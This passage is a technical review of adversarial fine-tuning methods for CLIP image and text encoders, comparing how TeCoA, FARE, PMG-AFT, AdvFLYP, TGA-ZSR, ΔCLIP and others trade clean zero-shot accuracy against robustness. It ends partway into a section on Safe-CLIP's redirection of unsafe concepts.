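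Resemblance to ImageNet probably explains part of this. Pet breeds are as finely divided as flowers, but accuracy on them falls only five points, and ImageNet contains many dog breeds. This fits Schlarmann and colleagues' point that TeCoA lets an image's embedding drift relative to sentences outside its list. Resemblance can't explain everything, because accuracy still falls 14 points on CIFAR-10, which contains ordinary animals and vehicles.

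Regularised AdvFLYP halves the accuracy loss on food images, to 14 points. But on EuroSAT, a set of satellite photos, it scores 24.43%, compared with 26.97% for TeCoA and 38.32% for CLIP. The 14-dataset average is therefore a misleading guide for a developer who works with satellite images.

### The tuning dataset conceals the damage

Developers often test a hardened encoder on the dataset they used to harden it. Xing and colleagues tested how misleading this is using four other datasets that share all or some of ImageNet's classes. These were ImageNet-R; ImageNet-Sketch, which has black-and-white drawings; ImageNet-A, which has natural photos that standard models get wrong; and ObjectNet, which has objects in odd positions and settings.

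| Test set | CLIP, clean | PMG-AFT, clean | AdvFLYP regularised, clean | PMG-AFT, PGD | AdvFLYP regularised, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 59.75 | 61.74 | 52.43 | 39.42 | 31.15 |
| ImageNet-R | 65.10 | 59.94 | 60.40 | 40.95 | 42.45 |
| ImageNet-A | 29.71 | 12.32 | 13.32 | 3.01 | 4.04 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 39.47 | 36.91 | 37.07 | 25.07 | 25.36 |
| ObjectNet | 33.28 | 21.47 | 22.36 | 9.61 | 10.72 |

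PMG-AFT raises clean accuracy on ImageNet by two points, so testing on ImageNet alone would miss its losses on other datasets. The model loses more than half of its original accuracy on ImageNet-A and more than a third on ObjectNet. All of ImageNet-A's classes appeared in training, so the losses aren't limited to unfamiliar classes. Unfamiliar classes may account for some of the loss on ObjectNet, which shares only 113 of its 313 classes with ImageNet.

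AdvFLYP does not train on ImageNet's labels, yet it loses about as much as PMG-AFT on ImageNet-A and ObjectNet, so training on ImageNet does not seem to cause those losses. AdvFLYP also loses seven points on ImageNet itself. PMG-AFT may well do similar damage to the encoder but offset it on ImageNet, the one dataset it trains on. Xing and colleagues take the rise in clean accuracy as a sign that the encoder has in some way memorised ImageNet's distribution.

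They also fine-tuned CLIP without any attacks, which gives a rough measure of how much the training data alone reduces accuracy. Training on 100,000 ImageNet photos raised ImageNet accuracy from 59.75% to 67.19% but lowered the 14-dataset average from 62.03% to 60.46%. Training on 100,000 web pairs left the average at about 62%. The narrower ImageNet data therefore lowered the average by 1.6 points, compared with 10.7 for TeCoA. Most of TeCoA's loss probably comes from the attacks, but TeCoA trained on twelve times as many photos, so the difference between the two figures doesn't exactly measure their effect.

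The choice of fine-tuning data can matter far more than this. Yu and colleagues ran a similar control on Tiny-ImageNet, which also has 100,000 photos but only 200 classes. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) notes that these photos are shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels. Fine-tuning without attacks lowered average accuracy across 16 datasets from 64.42% to 54.37%, and the same training with attacks lowered it to 43.36%. Fine-tuning on this narrow data therefore accounts for nearly half of the loss. Both averages include Tiny-ImageNet, where training raised accuracy, so the average loss on the other 15 datasets was larger.

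### Matching embeddings or matching predictions

PMG-AFT keeps the encoder close to the original by penalizing differences in predictions, and FARE does so by penalizing differences in embeddings. PMG-AFT's developers tested both penalties and reported that the one on predictions improved clean and robust accuracy, while the one on embeddings improved neither. Xing and colleagues repeated the test on TeCoA and AdvFLYP, measuring robust accuracy with AutoAttack.

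| Penalty added | AdvFLYP, clean | AdvFLYP, robust | TeCoA, clean | TeCoA, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.27 | 34.94 | 51.35 | 32.17 |
| Logit-level (predictions) | 53.86 | 37.40 | 54.25 | 33.89 |
| Feature-level (embeddings) | 57.50 | 35.01 | 52.31 | 32.94 |
| Both | 55.84 | 37.74 | 54.22 | 33.88 |

On TeCoA, the results mostly agree with the PMG-AFT paper. Matching predictions improves both clean accuracy and robustness, and matching embeddings adds less than a point to each. On AdvFLYP, matching embeddings raises clean accuracy by 3.2 points and leaves robustness almost unchanged, while matching predictions raises robustness by 2.5 points and slightly lowers clean accuracy. AdvFLYP with only the embedding-matching penalty has the highest clean accuracy of any version, 57.50%.

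Xing and colleagues attribute the difference to noise in web data. Attacks on badly captioned images can severely distort their embeddings, so a penalty on that distortion can prevent more of it.

This explanation does not cover a result in *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models*. Cui, Guan and Zhang (2026) trained on ImageNet, which has clean labels, at a budget of 2/255. Matching embeddings gave 58.69% clean and 34.44% robust accuracy, while matching predictions gave 54.81% and 34.91%. Matching embeddings therefore helped clean accuracy even without noisy captions.

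The choice of target may be the reason. Cui and colleagues, like FARE, match each altered photo to the original encoder's embedding of the clean photo, whereas Xing and colleagues match it to that encoder's embedding of the altered photo. The original encoder is fragile, and if the perturbation also fools it, the target is already wrong. The studies also differ in penalty strength, because Xing and colleagues weighted theirs equally without tuning.

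Cui and colleagues also work out which movements each penalty resists. Let $\Delta$ be the movement of an image's normalised embedding and $u_i$ the normalised embedding of sentence $i$. The image's lead for sentence $i$ over sentence $j$ changes by $(u_i-u_j)\cdot\Delta$. Matching embeddings penalises $\|\Delta\|^2$, which treats every direction alike. For small movements, matching predictions penalises approximately

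$$\frac{1}{4\tau^2}\sum_{i,j} p_i\,p_j\left[(u_i-u_j)\cdot\Delta\right]^2$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that the original encoder gives to sentence $i$. Suppose a photo has probabilities of 95% for dog, 4.7% for cat and 0.2% for horse. The penalty then protects the difference between dog and cat 475 times as strongly as the difference between cat and horse. The difference between two dishes that no sentence in the list mentions gets protection only by accident. That would explain why matching predictions on ImageNet does less for clean accuracy on other datasets.

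The distance that embeddings move is a poor guide to how much accuracy is lost, because accuracy depends on whether the movement changes how the sentences rank. AGFT, a 2026 method that trains on the original encoder's probabilities instead of hard labels, moves clean images further than TeCoA does. Cui and colleagues measured average squared distances of 0.599 for AGFT and 0.444 for TeCoA. Yet AGFT has a clean accuracy of 56.35%, compared with 49.20% for TeCoA.

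Cui and colleagues' method, TRAG, is designed to protect the useful directions without depending on a list of classes. It measures how the text encoder's output shifts when its input changes slightly, and penalises movement of the image embedding most strongly along those shifts. In their tests, TRAG reached 59.60% clean and 35.09% robust accuracy, each only about one point higher than simply matching embeddings.

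### How much of AdvFLYP's lead comes from its data

In the 14-dataset comparison, AdvFLYP trained on web image-text pairs while its rivals trained on ImageNet, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the training objective. Xing and colleagues ran two variants that help separate the effects of data and objective. One used the contrastive loss on ImageNet with ordinary class sentences and reached 51.66% clean accuracy and 31.23% robust accuracy, about the same as TeCoA, so changing the loss function alone makes little difference.

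For the other variant, Xing and colleagues used Qwen2.5-VL, a model that can describe images, to caption each ImageNet photo. Training on these captions with both penalties gave 36.93% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 33.89% for PMG-AFT and 37.74% for AdvFLYP on web data. Richer text on the same photos thus accounts for about three of the four points between PMG-AFT and AdvFLYP. This suggests that descriptive captions matter more for robustness than web images do, although Xing and colleagues credit the whole pretraining recipe.

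Cui and colleagues later trained every method on the same captions, from a collection of captioned web images called CC3M. They used the slightly larger ViT-B/16 and tested it at an attack budget of 2/255. AdvFLYP reached 57.00% clean accuracy and 28.98% robust accuracy. FARE beat it on both measures, with 59.37% and 30.14%, while PMG-AFT was less accurate on clean images but more robust, with 55.51% and 32.46%. AdvFLYP's overall lead in the earlier test disappeared once its rivals could use captions too. However, Cui and colleagues were promoting a competing method, and they also changed the budget and the encoder, so their result casts doubt on Xing and colleagues' ranking but doesn't establish a new one.

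### TGA-ZSR under AutoAttack

TGA-ZSR has about 38% robust accuracy under PGD and CW, among the best of the methods compared, but only 0.07% under AutoAttack, no better than CLIP with no hardening. The other hardened encoders score at most two points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD. The mean over three attacks, 25.41%, overstates TGA-ZSR's robustness because an attacker will use whichever attack works. AutoAttack is the better column for comparing all the methods.

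A collapse this large usually means that PGD did a poor job of finding adversarial examples and that the apparent robustness was never real. Yu and colleagues had found a smaller drop themselves. When trained on Tiny-ImageNet, TGA-ZSR scored 42.09% under 100-step PGD, 9.6 points above PMG-AFT, but under AutoAttack it scored 30.86% and PMG-AFT scored 30.78%. Yu and colleagues list the limited improvement against AutoAttack as a weakness of the method.

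They also used a different model for the AutoAttack test. The weight that keeps clean attention maps in place, $\beta$, was 0.05 in the main experiments but 0.009 in this one. The $\beta$ term involves only clean photos, yet adding it at full strength had raised accuracy under PGD from 31.71% to 41.96%. With the lower weight and the stronger attack, accuracy was back at about 31%. A large $\beta$ may make the loss hard for PGD to optimize without making the encoder safer. If Xing and colleagues used the larger value, that could account for their 0.07%. Running AutoAttack on the original model, with $\beta$ at 0.05, would test this.

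Cui and colleagues found no collapse when they trained TGA-ZSR on ImageNet, where it kept robust accuracy of 37.66% at a budget of 1/255 and 29.32% at 2/255. They tested with AutoAttack's two versions of PGD but left out Square Attack, which needs no gradients and so is the component most likely to expose a defence that merely misleads PGD. But Yu and colleagues ran the full AutoAttack, and their results show that near-zero robustness is not inevitable for this objective. The 0.07% comes from one trained copy of TGA-ZSR, and the method's real robustness remains uncertain.

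### Rankings that depend on the tester

In each of these studies, the researchers compared their own method with others they had retrained themselves, and small choices in retraining can move the results by several points. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* reports, for example, that TeCoA's original recipe used two search steps, ten passes through the data and an older optimiser, and that Schlarmann and colleagues got better results with ten search steps, two passes and a newer optimiser. It also notes that TGA-ZSR's settings were chosen for Tiny-ImageNet and work less well on ImageNet.

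The next table gives three versions of the same comparison, all with ViT-B/32 and a perturbation budget of 1/255. Clean loss is the drop in clean accuracy from unmodified CLIP, in percentage points. Robust accuracy is in per cent, measured under the full AutoAttack for Yu and Xing and under the two PGD versions for Cui. The datasets differ, so only figures within a column are comparable.

| Method | Yu, clean loss | Yu, robust | Xing, clean loss | Xing, robust | Cui, clean loss | Cui, robust |
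|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA | 18.6 | 26.6 | 10.7 | 32.2 | 9.3 | 38.4 |
| PMG-AFT | 17.8 | 30.8 | 7.8 | 33.9 | 6.0 | 42.7 |
| TGA-ZSR | 8.0 | 30.9 | 8.8 | 0.1 | 7.2 | 37.7 |
| FARE | 4.6 | 19.8 | 2.6 | 21.0 | 3.7 | 38.7 |

All three groups found that TeCoA loses the most clean accuracy and FARE the least. This is the best-supported finding in the comparison, and the training objectives explain it: FARE's objective consists entirely of keeping the encoder close to the original, while TeCoA's has no term that does this. The groups disagree about the order of PMG-AFT and TGA-ZSR. Yu and colleagues, who developed TGA-ZSR, found that it loses much less than PMG-AFT, but both later groups found that it loses slightly more. Their two figures for TGA-ZSR come from two different models, so no single encoder achieved that combination.

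The studies disagree most about FARE's robustness. Xing and colleagues put it 11 points behind TeCoA, which makes FARE look like a method that preserves accuracy by giving up protection. Cui and colleagues find the two equally robust, so TeCoA has no advantage in their test. The difference may come from the number of steps used to search for a perturbation of each training image. Schlarmann and colleagues used ten, while Xing and colleagues describe using two for all their experiments. A short search suits FARE badly because the encoder being trained starts out identical to the original, so the distance between their outputs for an unaltered image is zero. The gradient of the loss is also zero there, so the first step has no direction to follow unless the search starts from a random perturbation.

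Cui and colleagues' averages are also biased, because ImageNet is one of their 16 datasets. At 2/255, TRAG raises clean accuracy on ImageNet from 61.89% to 71.16%. Without ImageNet, its average loss in clean accuracy is 7.0 points instead of 6.0, and its lead over FARE shrinks from 2.5 points to 1.7.

### Other wordings and larger budgets

The attacker in these tests usually aims at a single sentence template, a limitation that retraining can't fix. Zhang and colleagues altered photos from six animal classes to lower their similarity to sentences like "A photo of a dog", and the attack succeeded on every photo. They then scored the same photos against richer descriptions of each class. Similarity fell for only 64.8% of them, and for 28.6% when the score also compared separate parts of the image with the descriptions. Robust accuracy therefore depends on the wording as well as the encoder.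 Richer wording isn't necessarily a defence, because an attacker who knows the descriptions could aim at those instead.

A budget of 1/255 is also very small. Xing and colleagues tested their encoders against stronger attacks than they had trained for. Robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 16.57% for TeCoA and 20.35% for regularised AdvFLYP at 2/255, and fell to 2.49% and 3.98% at 4/255. These methods lose six to eleven points of clean accuracy but provide almost no protection at 4/255, where the perturbation is still hard to see.

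Training for larger budgets improves robustness to stronger attacks but reduces clean accuracy much further. Cui and colleagues retrained each method at four budgets and tested it at the same budget. Unmodified CLIP had a clean accuracy of 65.60%. Between 1/255 and 4/255, clean accuracy fell from 56.31% to 37.45% for TeCoA, from 61.90% to 47.74% for FARE and from 59.58% to 42.01% for PMG-AFT. PMG-AFT was four points more robust than FARE at the smallest budget, but at the largest its robust accuracy was 17.59% against FARE's 17.88%, and its clean accuracy was almost six points lower. TRAG did best at 4/255, with 54.55% clean and 22.18% robust accuracy. Its clean accuracy was still 11 points below that of unmodified CLIP, and attacks succeeded on more than half of the images it could otherwise classify.

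## Changing the data, the scale or the encoder to reduce the loss

The hardened encoders compared so far were all made by briefly training a finished CLIP model further, usually on ImageNet. Their loss of accuracy could come from robustness itself or from this training procedure. Changing one part of the procedure at a time would help distinguish these explanations, though the most striking experiment changes many parts at once.

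### Adversarial training from the start

In *Double Visual Defense*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained a new image encoder, ΔCLIP, on altered images from the start. As in AdvFLYP, the images are altered by attacks that target the match between images and their captions. The images come from DataComp-1B, a very large web collection. Half of the captions are the original web text and half are machine-written. They first trained the text encoder on ordinary data, then froze it.

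To limit the cost, they used small images and short searches for most of the run:

| Stage | Image size | Search steps | Budget | Images seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 112 × 112 | 2 | 4/255 | 5.12 billion |
| 2 | 224 × 224 | 3 | 4/255 | 512 million |
| 3 | 336 × 336 | 4 | 8/255 | 128 million |

Training ΔCLIP took about a week on a TPU v4-512 pod, a large cluster of Google's AI chips, and processed over 2,000 times as many images as Schlarmann and colleagues' short fine-tuning. They estimate that their fine-tuning takes about 0.2% of the compute used to train the original CLIP.

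The next table compares ΔCLIP with TeCoA and FARE encoders hardened at 4/255, and with two ordinary encoders, OpenAI's CLIP and OpenCLIP, a version of CLIP trained on the public LAION-400M collection. Robust accuracy was measured at 4/255 on 1,000 images per dataset, using AutoAttack's two versions of PGD. The last row averages the 14 datasets other than ImageNet; Xing and colleagues used a different 14.

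| Dataset | CLIP, clean | OpenCLIP, clean | TeCoA, clean | FARE, clean | ΔCLIP, clean | TeCoA, robust | FARE, robust | ΔCLIP, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.5 | 72.8 | 74.9 | 70.8 | 74.8 | 42.5 | 35.4 | 60.0 |
| ImageNet-A | 70.8 | 46.5 | 19.8 | 23.7 | 46.1 | 3.0 | 2.6 | 21.6 |
| ObjectNet | 68.9 | 59.9 | 39.6 | 43.9 | 63.3 | 13.1 | 9.7 | 42.9 |
| Car models | 77.9 | 89.6 | 37.8 | 63.8 | 91.7 | 8.5 | 12.7 | 88.0 |
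| CIFAR-10 | 95.6 | 94.7 | 78.4 | 76.3 | 95.1 | 29.7 | 27.2 | 68.0 |
| Flower species | 79.2 | 75.6 | 38.4 | 58.0 | 77.0 | 12.4 | 12.2 | 66.8 |
| EuroSAT | 62.6 | 62.3 | 22.5 | 18.2 | 37.8 | 6.5 | 11.1 | 5.0 |
| Mean of 14 | 72.2 | 69.8 | 48.7 | 55.4 | 70.9 | 23.8 | 22.9 | 54.2 |

Average clean accuracy is 23.5 points below CLIP's for TeCoA, 16.8 points below for FARE and only 1.3 points below for ΔCLIP, which is also more than twice as robust as either of the other two. An encoder can therefore resist attacks at 4/255 and still match the ordinary CLIP on most of these datasets, so robustness at that budget does not require most of the accuracy loss seen in TeCoA and FARE.

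Training on attacks may still have lowered ΔCLIP's clean accuracy. ΔCLIP is a larger encoder (ViT-H/14 instead of ViT-L/14), takes larger images and was trained on different data. It was also trained to write captions, which Wang and colleagues say improves both clean accuracy and robustness. Any of these differences could have raised clean accuracy and hidden a loss from the attacks. Their tables don't include an encoder of the same size trained on the same data without attacks, which would be the right comparison.

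Pretraining data alone can change accuracy substantially. CLIP and OpenCLIP are both ordinary encoders of the same size, yet CLIP scores 24 points higher on ImageNet-A and OpenCLIP scores 12 points higher on car models. ΔCLIP scores close to OpenCLIP on both, so its 14-point lead over CLIP on cars and its 25-point deficit on ImageNet-A probably both come from the web data.

EuroSAT, a set of satellite photos, is the clear exception. ΔCLIP is about 25 points below both ordinary encoders on clean images, and under attack it is worse than TeCoA and FARE. Other web-trained encoders reach 62%, so the choice of web data is not an obvious explanation. Land use may be hard to recognise without the fine, fragile patterns that adversarial training discourages, in which case part of this loss may be unavoidable. ΔCLIP was also trained mostly on very small images, which is another possible cause.

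Wang and colleagues attribute the losses of TeCoA and FARE to overfitting to ImageNet, whose images are less varied than the web's. Variety is probably only part of the explanation. Like ΔCLIP, AdvFLYP replaced ImageNet with web data, but only in a short round of fine-tuning, and its regularised version still lost 6.2 points at a budget of only 1/255. ΔCLIP changed the length of training and the size of the encoder along with the data, so the experiment can't show how much each change helped.

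### Encoder size and learning rate

Schlarmann and colleagues applied FARE at 4/255 to two sizes of CLIP, and the larger one lost less accuracy. Average clean accuracy on 13 datasets other than ImageNet fell by 15.5 points for ViT-B/32 (from 64.1% to 48.6%) and by 12.0 points for the larger ViT-L/14 (from 73.1% to 61.1%). ViT-L/14 was also more robust, with 32.4% accuracy under a 4/255 attack compared with 21.9% for ViT-B/32. This comparison isolates size better than the one with ΔCLIP because the hardening method and its data stay the same. However, ViT-L/14 also divides each image into finer patches (14 pixels wide instead of 32), so size may not explain the whole difference.

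Lowering the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, can reduce the loss of clean accuracy without the extra compute a larger encoder needs every time it is used. Schlarmann and colleagues tried two rates on ViT-B/32. Clean accuracy was 48.6% with the lower rate and 44.4% with a rate ten times higher. Average robust accuracy was almost the same at 2/255, but at 4/255 it was about two points lower with the lower rate.

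On ImageNet, however, the higher rate gave better robust accuracy at 4/255, 20.2% against 14.8%. Choosing the rate by its ImageNet score would have lost four points of clean accuracy elsewhere, so Schlarmann and colleagues chose the lower rate.

### The training budget

A developer can also reduce the loss by training for less robustness. Schlarmann and colleagues trained FARE and TeCoA encoders at 2/255 and at 4/255 and tested each one at both strengths. Their results for ViT-L/14 are averaged over the same 13 datasets.

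| Encoder | Training budget | Clean | Robust at 2/255 | Robust at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | none | 73.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| FARE | 2/255 | 67.0 | 43.1 | 20.5 |
| FARE | 4/255 | 61.1 | 45.9 | 32.4 |
| TeCoA | 2/255 | 60.0 | 43.6 | 27.0 |
| TeCoA | 4/255 | 54.2 | 42.3 | 31.9 |

Halving FARE's training budget from 4/255 to 2/255 raises clean accuracy by 5.9 points but lowers robustness by 2.8 points against weak attacks and 11.9 against strong ones. For TeCoA, the larger budget has almost no benefit if the attacks are weak, because the version trained at 4/255 is less accurate than the one trained at 2/255 both on clean images and under 2/255 attacks. FARE trained at 4/255 also beats TeCoA trained at 2/255 in every column, so a better objective can preserve as much clean accuracy as a halved budget without reducing robustness.

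Which budget is better depends on how many images an attacker has altered. If that share is $a$, the larger budget gives more correct answers overall when

$$a > \frac{c}{c+g}$$

where $c$ is the clean accuracy it gives up and $g$ the robust accuracy it gains. For FARE, $c$ is 5.9. Against attacks at 4/255, $g$ is 11.9, and the larger budget is better if attackers have altered more than 33% of the images. Against attacks at 2/255, $g$ is only 2.8 and the threshold is 68%. Few systems face anything like that. The calculation does count every mistake equally, though, and a mistake that an attacker chose can do far more harm than an ordinary one.

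The loss is also uneven across datasets. FARE trained at 2/255 loses 37 points on EuroSAT, a set of satellite photos, which accounts for nearly half of its total loss across the 13 datasets. It loses an average of 3.3 points on the other 12, and gains slightly on one of them, Caltech, a set of everyday objects. The smaller budget is therefore a better trade-off than the average suggests for a system that will never process satellite photos.

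### Captions instead of class names

The text used in training can change too. Xing and colleagues found that captioning the ImageNet photos brought most of AdvFLYP's gain in robustness over PMG-AFT. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* tests the same idea with tighter controls, in a method called QT-AFT (quality text-guided adversarial fine-tuning). A vision-language model, InternVL-2.5-8B, first describes each ImageNet photo in about 50 words. The loss then adds a caption term to FARE's:

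$$L_{\text{QT-AFT}} = \left\|\phi(x+\delta)-\phi_0(x)\right\|^2 - \lambda \log \frac{e^{\cos(\phi(x+\delta),\,\psi(t))/\tau}}{\sum_{j} e^{\cos(\phi(x+\delta),\,\psi(t_j))/\tau}}$$

Here $t$ is the photo's own caption, the $t_j$ are all the captions in the batch and $\lambda$ is 10. The search therefore moves the altered photo away from both its original embedding and its caption.

The controls change only the text. All versions use ViT-B/16 and a perturbation budget of 4/255. The scores are averages over 16 datasets other than ImageNet, and robust accuracy is measured with AutoAttack.

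| Text used in training | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|
| None (FARE) | 50.3 | 22.4 |
| Class names | 49.7 | 23.3 |
| Full captions | 51.6 | 25.8 |
| Captions, nouns only | 51.1 | 25.6 |
| Captions without adjectives and adverbs | 51.1 | 24.3 |
| Captions without nouns | 49.9 | 23.2 |
| Captions with the words shuffled | 49.9 | 24.0 |

Replacing class names with captions raises clean accuracy by 1.9 points and robustness by 2.5 points. The table has no row for unmodified CLIP, so we can't tell how much of the total loss remains. But all the encoders learned from the same photos, so this part of the loss comes from poor text and is avoidable. Avoiding it requires one description per training photo. A captioning model a quarter of the size still gave 50.9% clean accuracy and 24.7% robustness.

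In the paper's own table, using only the nouns gives 0.2 points less robustness than using the full captions, a gap too small to mean much when each dataset contributes only 1,000 test images. This casts doubt on the paper's conclusion that adjectives, adverbs and word order matter because they describe more than the objects. Most of the benefit may come from the nouns, which list everything in the photo, whereas a class name picks out only one object.

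On the larger ViT-L/14, QT-AFT raises average clean accuracy on 12 datasets from FARE's 54.5% to 57.2%, but average robust accuracy falls from 25.5% to 24.7%. The fall comes from one dataset, PCAM, where the task is to detect cancer in tissue samples. FARE scores exactly 48.0% on PCAM both with and without an attack. An encoder that gave every image the same answer would also score the same in both cases, because an attack could not change its answer. QT-AFT scores 60.7% on clean PCAM images and 28.4% under attack, so its answers do depend on the image. Without PCAM, QT-AFT's average robust accuracy is 24.3% and FARE's is 23.5%.

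### Attacking several descriptions at once

Zhang and colleagues found that an attack on the sentence "A photo of a dog" may not work against other descriptions of dogs. Their method, SAFT (semantic-aware adversarial fine-tuning), therefore trains on attacks against several descriptions at once. For each class, a language model answers questions such as "What does a dog look like?" SAFT keeps the five answers whose embeddings are closest to that of the class name, which removes descriptions the language model got badly wrong. The attack then alters the photo to lower its average similarity to all five. The rest of SAFT's loss comes from TGA-ZSR, which is therefore the natural baseline.

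Zhang and colleagues trained on Tiny-ImageNet with ViT-B/32 and a budget of 1/255. On 15 other datasets, SAFT averaged 55.3% clean accuracy and TGA-ZSR 54.6%. Under PGD, SAFT's robust accuracy was 35.4%, almost four points higher than TGA-ZSR's. Under AutoAttack the lead shrank to 1.2 points (30.1% against 28.9%). The smaller lead is the safer estimate, especially as PGD has overstated TGA-ZSR's robustness before. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* reports that TGA-ZSR trained at 4/255 has only 10.3% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, less than half of TeCoA's.

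The filtering matters as much as the descriptions. Without it, SAFT's clean accuracy is 54.5%, no better than TGA-ZSR's, and its robustness under PGD falls by 1.7 points. SAFT also needs about 80% more memory than TGA-ZSR and takes 40% longer to train.

SAFT loses eight points of clean accuracy against Yu and colleagues' figure for unmodified CLIP on all 16 datasets. It can appear to lose none in the results because the row for CLIP, at 52.7%, shows CLIP after ordinary fine-tuning on Tiny-ImageNet, which had already lowered its accuracy by about ten points.

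Better training photos seem to help more than better descriptions. A second version of SAFT, whose descriptions come from a model that also sees example photos, averaged 56.0% clean accuracy after training on Tiny-ImageNet and 63.7% after training on the full ImageNet. The gain may not come entirely from the data, because the two averages differ in one of the datasets they include and the ImageNet run lasted one pass instead of ten. Zhang and colleagues also report a large gain in robustness for ViT-L/14, but three of SAFT's scores under attack are identical to its clean scores to two decimal places. This looks like a mistake in the table, so the average that includes those scores is unreliable.

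### Hardening the text encoder

All of these methods leave the text encoder alone, so a typing error in a sentence can still move its embedding a long way. Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness in Both Domains*, harden the text side with LEAF (Levenshtein efficient adversarial finetuning). The Levenshtein distance between two sentences, $d$, is the number of single characters that someone must insert, delete or replace to turn one into the other. With $\psi$ as the text encoder in training and $\psi_0$ as the original, the objective is FARE's with sentences in place of images:

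$$\min_{\psi} \sum_i \max_{d(t_i,\,t')\le k} \left\|\psi(t') - \psi_0(t_i)\right\|^2$$

Text has no pixels to adjust by small amounts, so PGD doesn't apply. LEAF searches in two rounds instead:

1. Pick 50 random positions in the sentence, put a space at each in turn, and keep the position where this moves the embedding furthest.
2. Try 50 random characters at that position and keep the worst.

This takes 3.2 seconds for a batch of 128 sentences. Charmer, a more thorough attack, takes 15 seconds in its fastest version and 118 in a slower one, but training with it gives almost the same robustness.

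Abad Rocamora and colleagues tested the encoder on AG-News, where it has to match news texts with their topics. With one character changed in each text, its accuracy was 63.3%, compared with 44.5% for ordinary CLIP. Even training on random typing errors, without searching for the worst one, gave about half of that gain.

When the search could make any one-character change, ImageNet accuracy fell from 74.7% to 65.5%, even though the image encoder was unchanged. Accuracy fell because the altered text encoder embeds the class sentences used to classify the images. For example, changing one letter turns "cat" into "car". Training then pulls the embedding of "a photo of a car" towards that of "a photo of a cat", which makes the two classes harder to tell apart.

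The remedy is to restrict the search to changes that don't create a new English word, so "cat" can become "cxt" but not "car". Abad Rocamora and colleagues report that this rule gives a similar gain on news texts with only a minimal fall in image accuracy. Most of the nine-point loss thus came from teaching the encoder to ignore differences that carry meaning. The rule probably can't remove all such cases, since names, product codes and foreign words can also differ by one character.

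LEAF also trains the text encoder separately from the image encoder. Each encoder learns to reproduce its own original embeddings, so a LEAF text encoder still works with a FARE image encoder, and the pair resists attacks on both images and text. This may explain why LEAF did better than the method of Xing and colleagues, which trained the two encoders together and lost both clean and robust accuracy.

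### Merging weights and defending at test time

Two other approaches start from encoders that already exist. Weight merging averages the original and hardened weights, $\theta_0$ and $\theta_r$:

$$\theta_\lambda = (1-\lambda)\,\theta_0 + \lambda\,\theta_r$$

*Tug-of-War No More* (Dong et al., 2026) applies merging to this trade-off. Merging two encoders needs no further training and produces a single encoder that takes no more compute to run than the original. The merged encoder is meant to keep most of the clean accuracy of one and most of the robustness of the other.

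An invented example shows why a plain average might not do this. Suppose the original encoder puts a dog photo 0.03 closer to "dog" than to "cat", and an attack can reduce this lead by 0.10. In the hardened encoder the lead is 0.02, and the attack can reduce it by only 0.01. If similarities changed in proportion to the weights, an even mixture would have a lead of 0.025, and the attack could reduce it by up to 0.055, enough to change the label. The photo is certain to be safe only when $\lambda$ is above 0.875, where the mixture recovers little of the lead lost to hardening. Real networks are not linear in their weights, so merging may work better or worse than this. One way to improve merging is to mix each layer in a different proportion. In *What Makes VLMs Robust?*, most of the robustness came from the early layers, which suggests keeping those hardened and restoring more of the later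 ones.

Test-time defences change the incoming image rather than the encoder's weights. In a counterattack, the approach behind *Diversifying Counterattacks*, the defender adds a second small perturbation to the image before classifying it, to push its embedding away from where an attacker may have moved it. Because the weights don't change, any system that skips the defence works exactly as before.

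This defence moves the extra computation to every use of the encoder. Finding the second perturbation takes gradient steps, each requiring roughly as much computation as three ordinary runs of the network, so four steps would make classification take about 13 times as much computation. Clean accuracy can still fall, because the defender doesn't know which images an attacker has altered and may disturb ordinary ones. The protection is also harder to measure than that of a hardened encoder. An attacker who knows about the defence can search for a perturbation that survives it, so a test in which the attacker ignores the defence gives little evidence of how well it would withstand such an attack.

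## Redirecting unsafe concepts: the cost of safety and the cost of fine-tuning

Adversarial fine-tuning and LEAF aim to keep an input's embedding in place when someone tampers with the input. Redirection has to move embeddings a long way, because an encoder that recognises a violent photo is working as it was trained to. Safe-CLIP, the redirection method of Poppi and colleagues, lost 22 points of zero-shot accuracy in a later test by Yousaf and colleagues. About a third of that loss also appeared in an encoder trained only on safe images and captions.

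### Training on quadruplets

Poppi and colleagues trained on quadruplets of a safe image, its caption, and unsafe versions of both. The safe pairs come from COCO, a standard collection of captioned photos of everyday scenes. To make the unsafe captions, they fine-tuned the language model Llama 2 on 100 hand-picked pairs of safe and unsafe sentences, covering 20 categories such as violence, nudity, drug use and theft. A second round of training favoured unsafe sentences that kept more of the original meaning. An image generator trained on explicit material then produced a picture for each unsafe caption. The resulting dataset, ViSU (Visual Safe-Unsafe), has 165,000 quadruplets.

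The training loss compares the encoders in training with frozen copies of the originals. Each kind of input has two targets, both embedded by the frozen copies:

| Input | Contrastive target | Same-type target |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe image | Safe caption | Safe image |
| Unsafe caption | Safe image | Safe caption |
| Safe image | Its own caption | Itself |
| Safe caption | Its own image | Itself |

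The terms in the first two rows redirect unsafe content, and those in the last two preserve safe content. The contrastive terms work like CLIP's original loss, while the same-type terms only raise the cosine similarity to a single target.

The same-type terms prevent a large loss of retrieval accuracy on safe data. Poppi and colleagues tested this on a large OpenCLIP encoder (ViT-H/14) by measuring how often a safe caption retrieves its own image first. The original encoder scored 49.9% and Safe-CLIP 48.3%, but without the same-type terms the score fell to 35.4%.

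Part of what Safe-CLIP calls preservation, however, is ordinary fine-tuning on a narrow dataset. Before training starts, every safe item already has its original embedding, so the same-type preservation terms alone would leave the encoder unchanged. The contrastive preservation terms change it because they keep pulling COCO photos towards their captions.

### How a batch pushes good alternatives away

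The contrastive redirection term for unsafe images is

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \log p_{ii}, \qquad p_{ij} = \frac{e^{\cos(\mathcal{V}(v_i^\star),\,\mathcal{T}_0(t_j))/\tau}}{\sum_{k} e^{\cos(\mathcal{V}(v_i^\star),\,\mathcal{T}_0(t_k))/\tau}}$$

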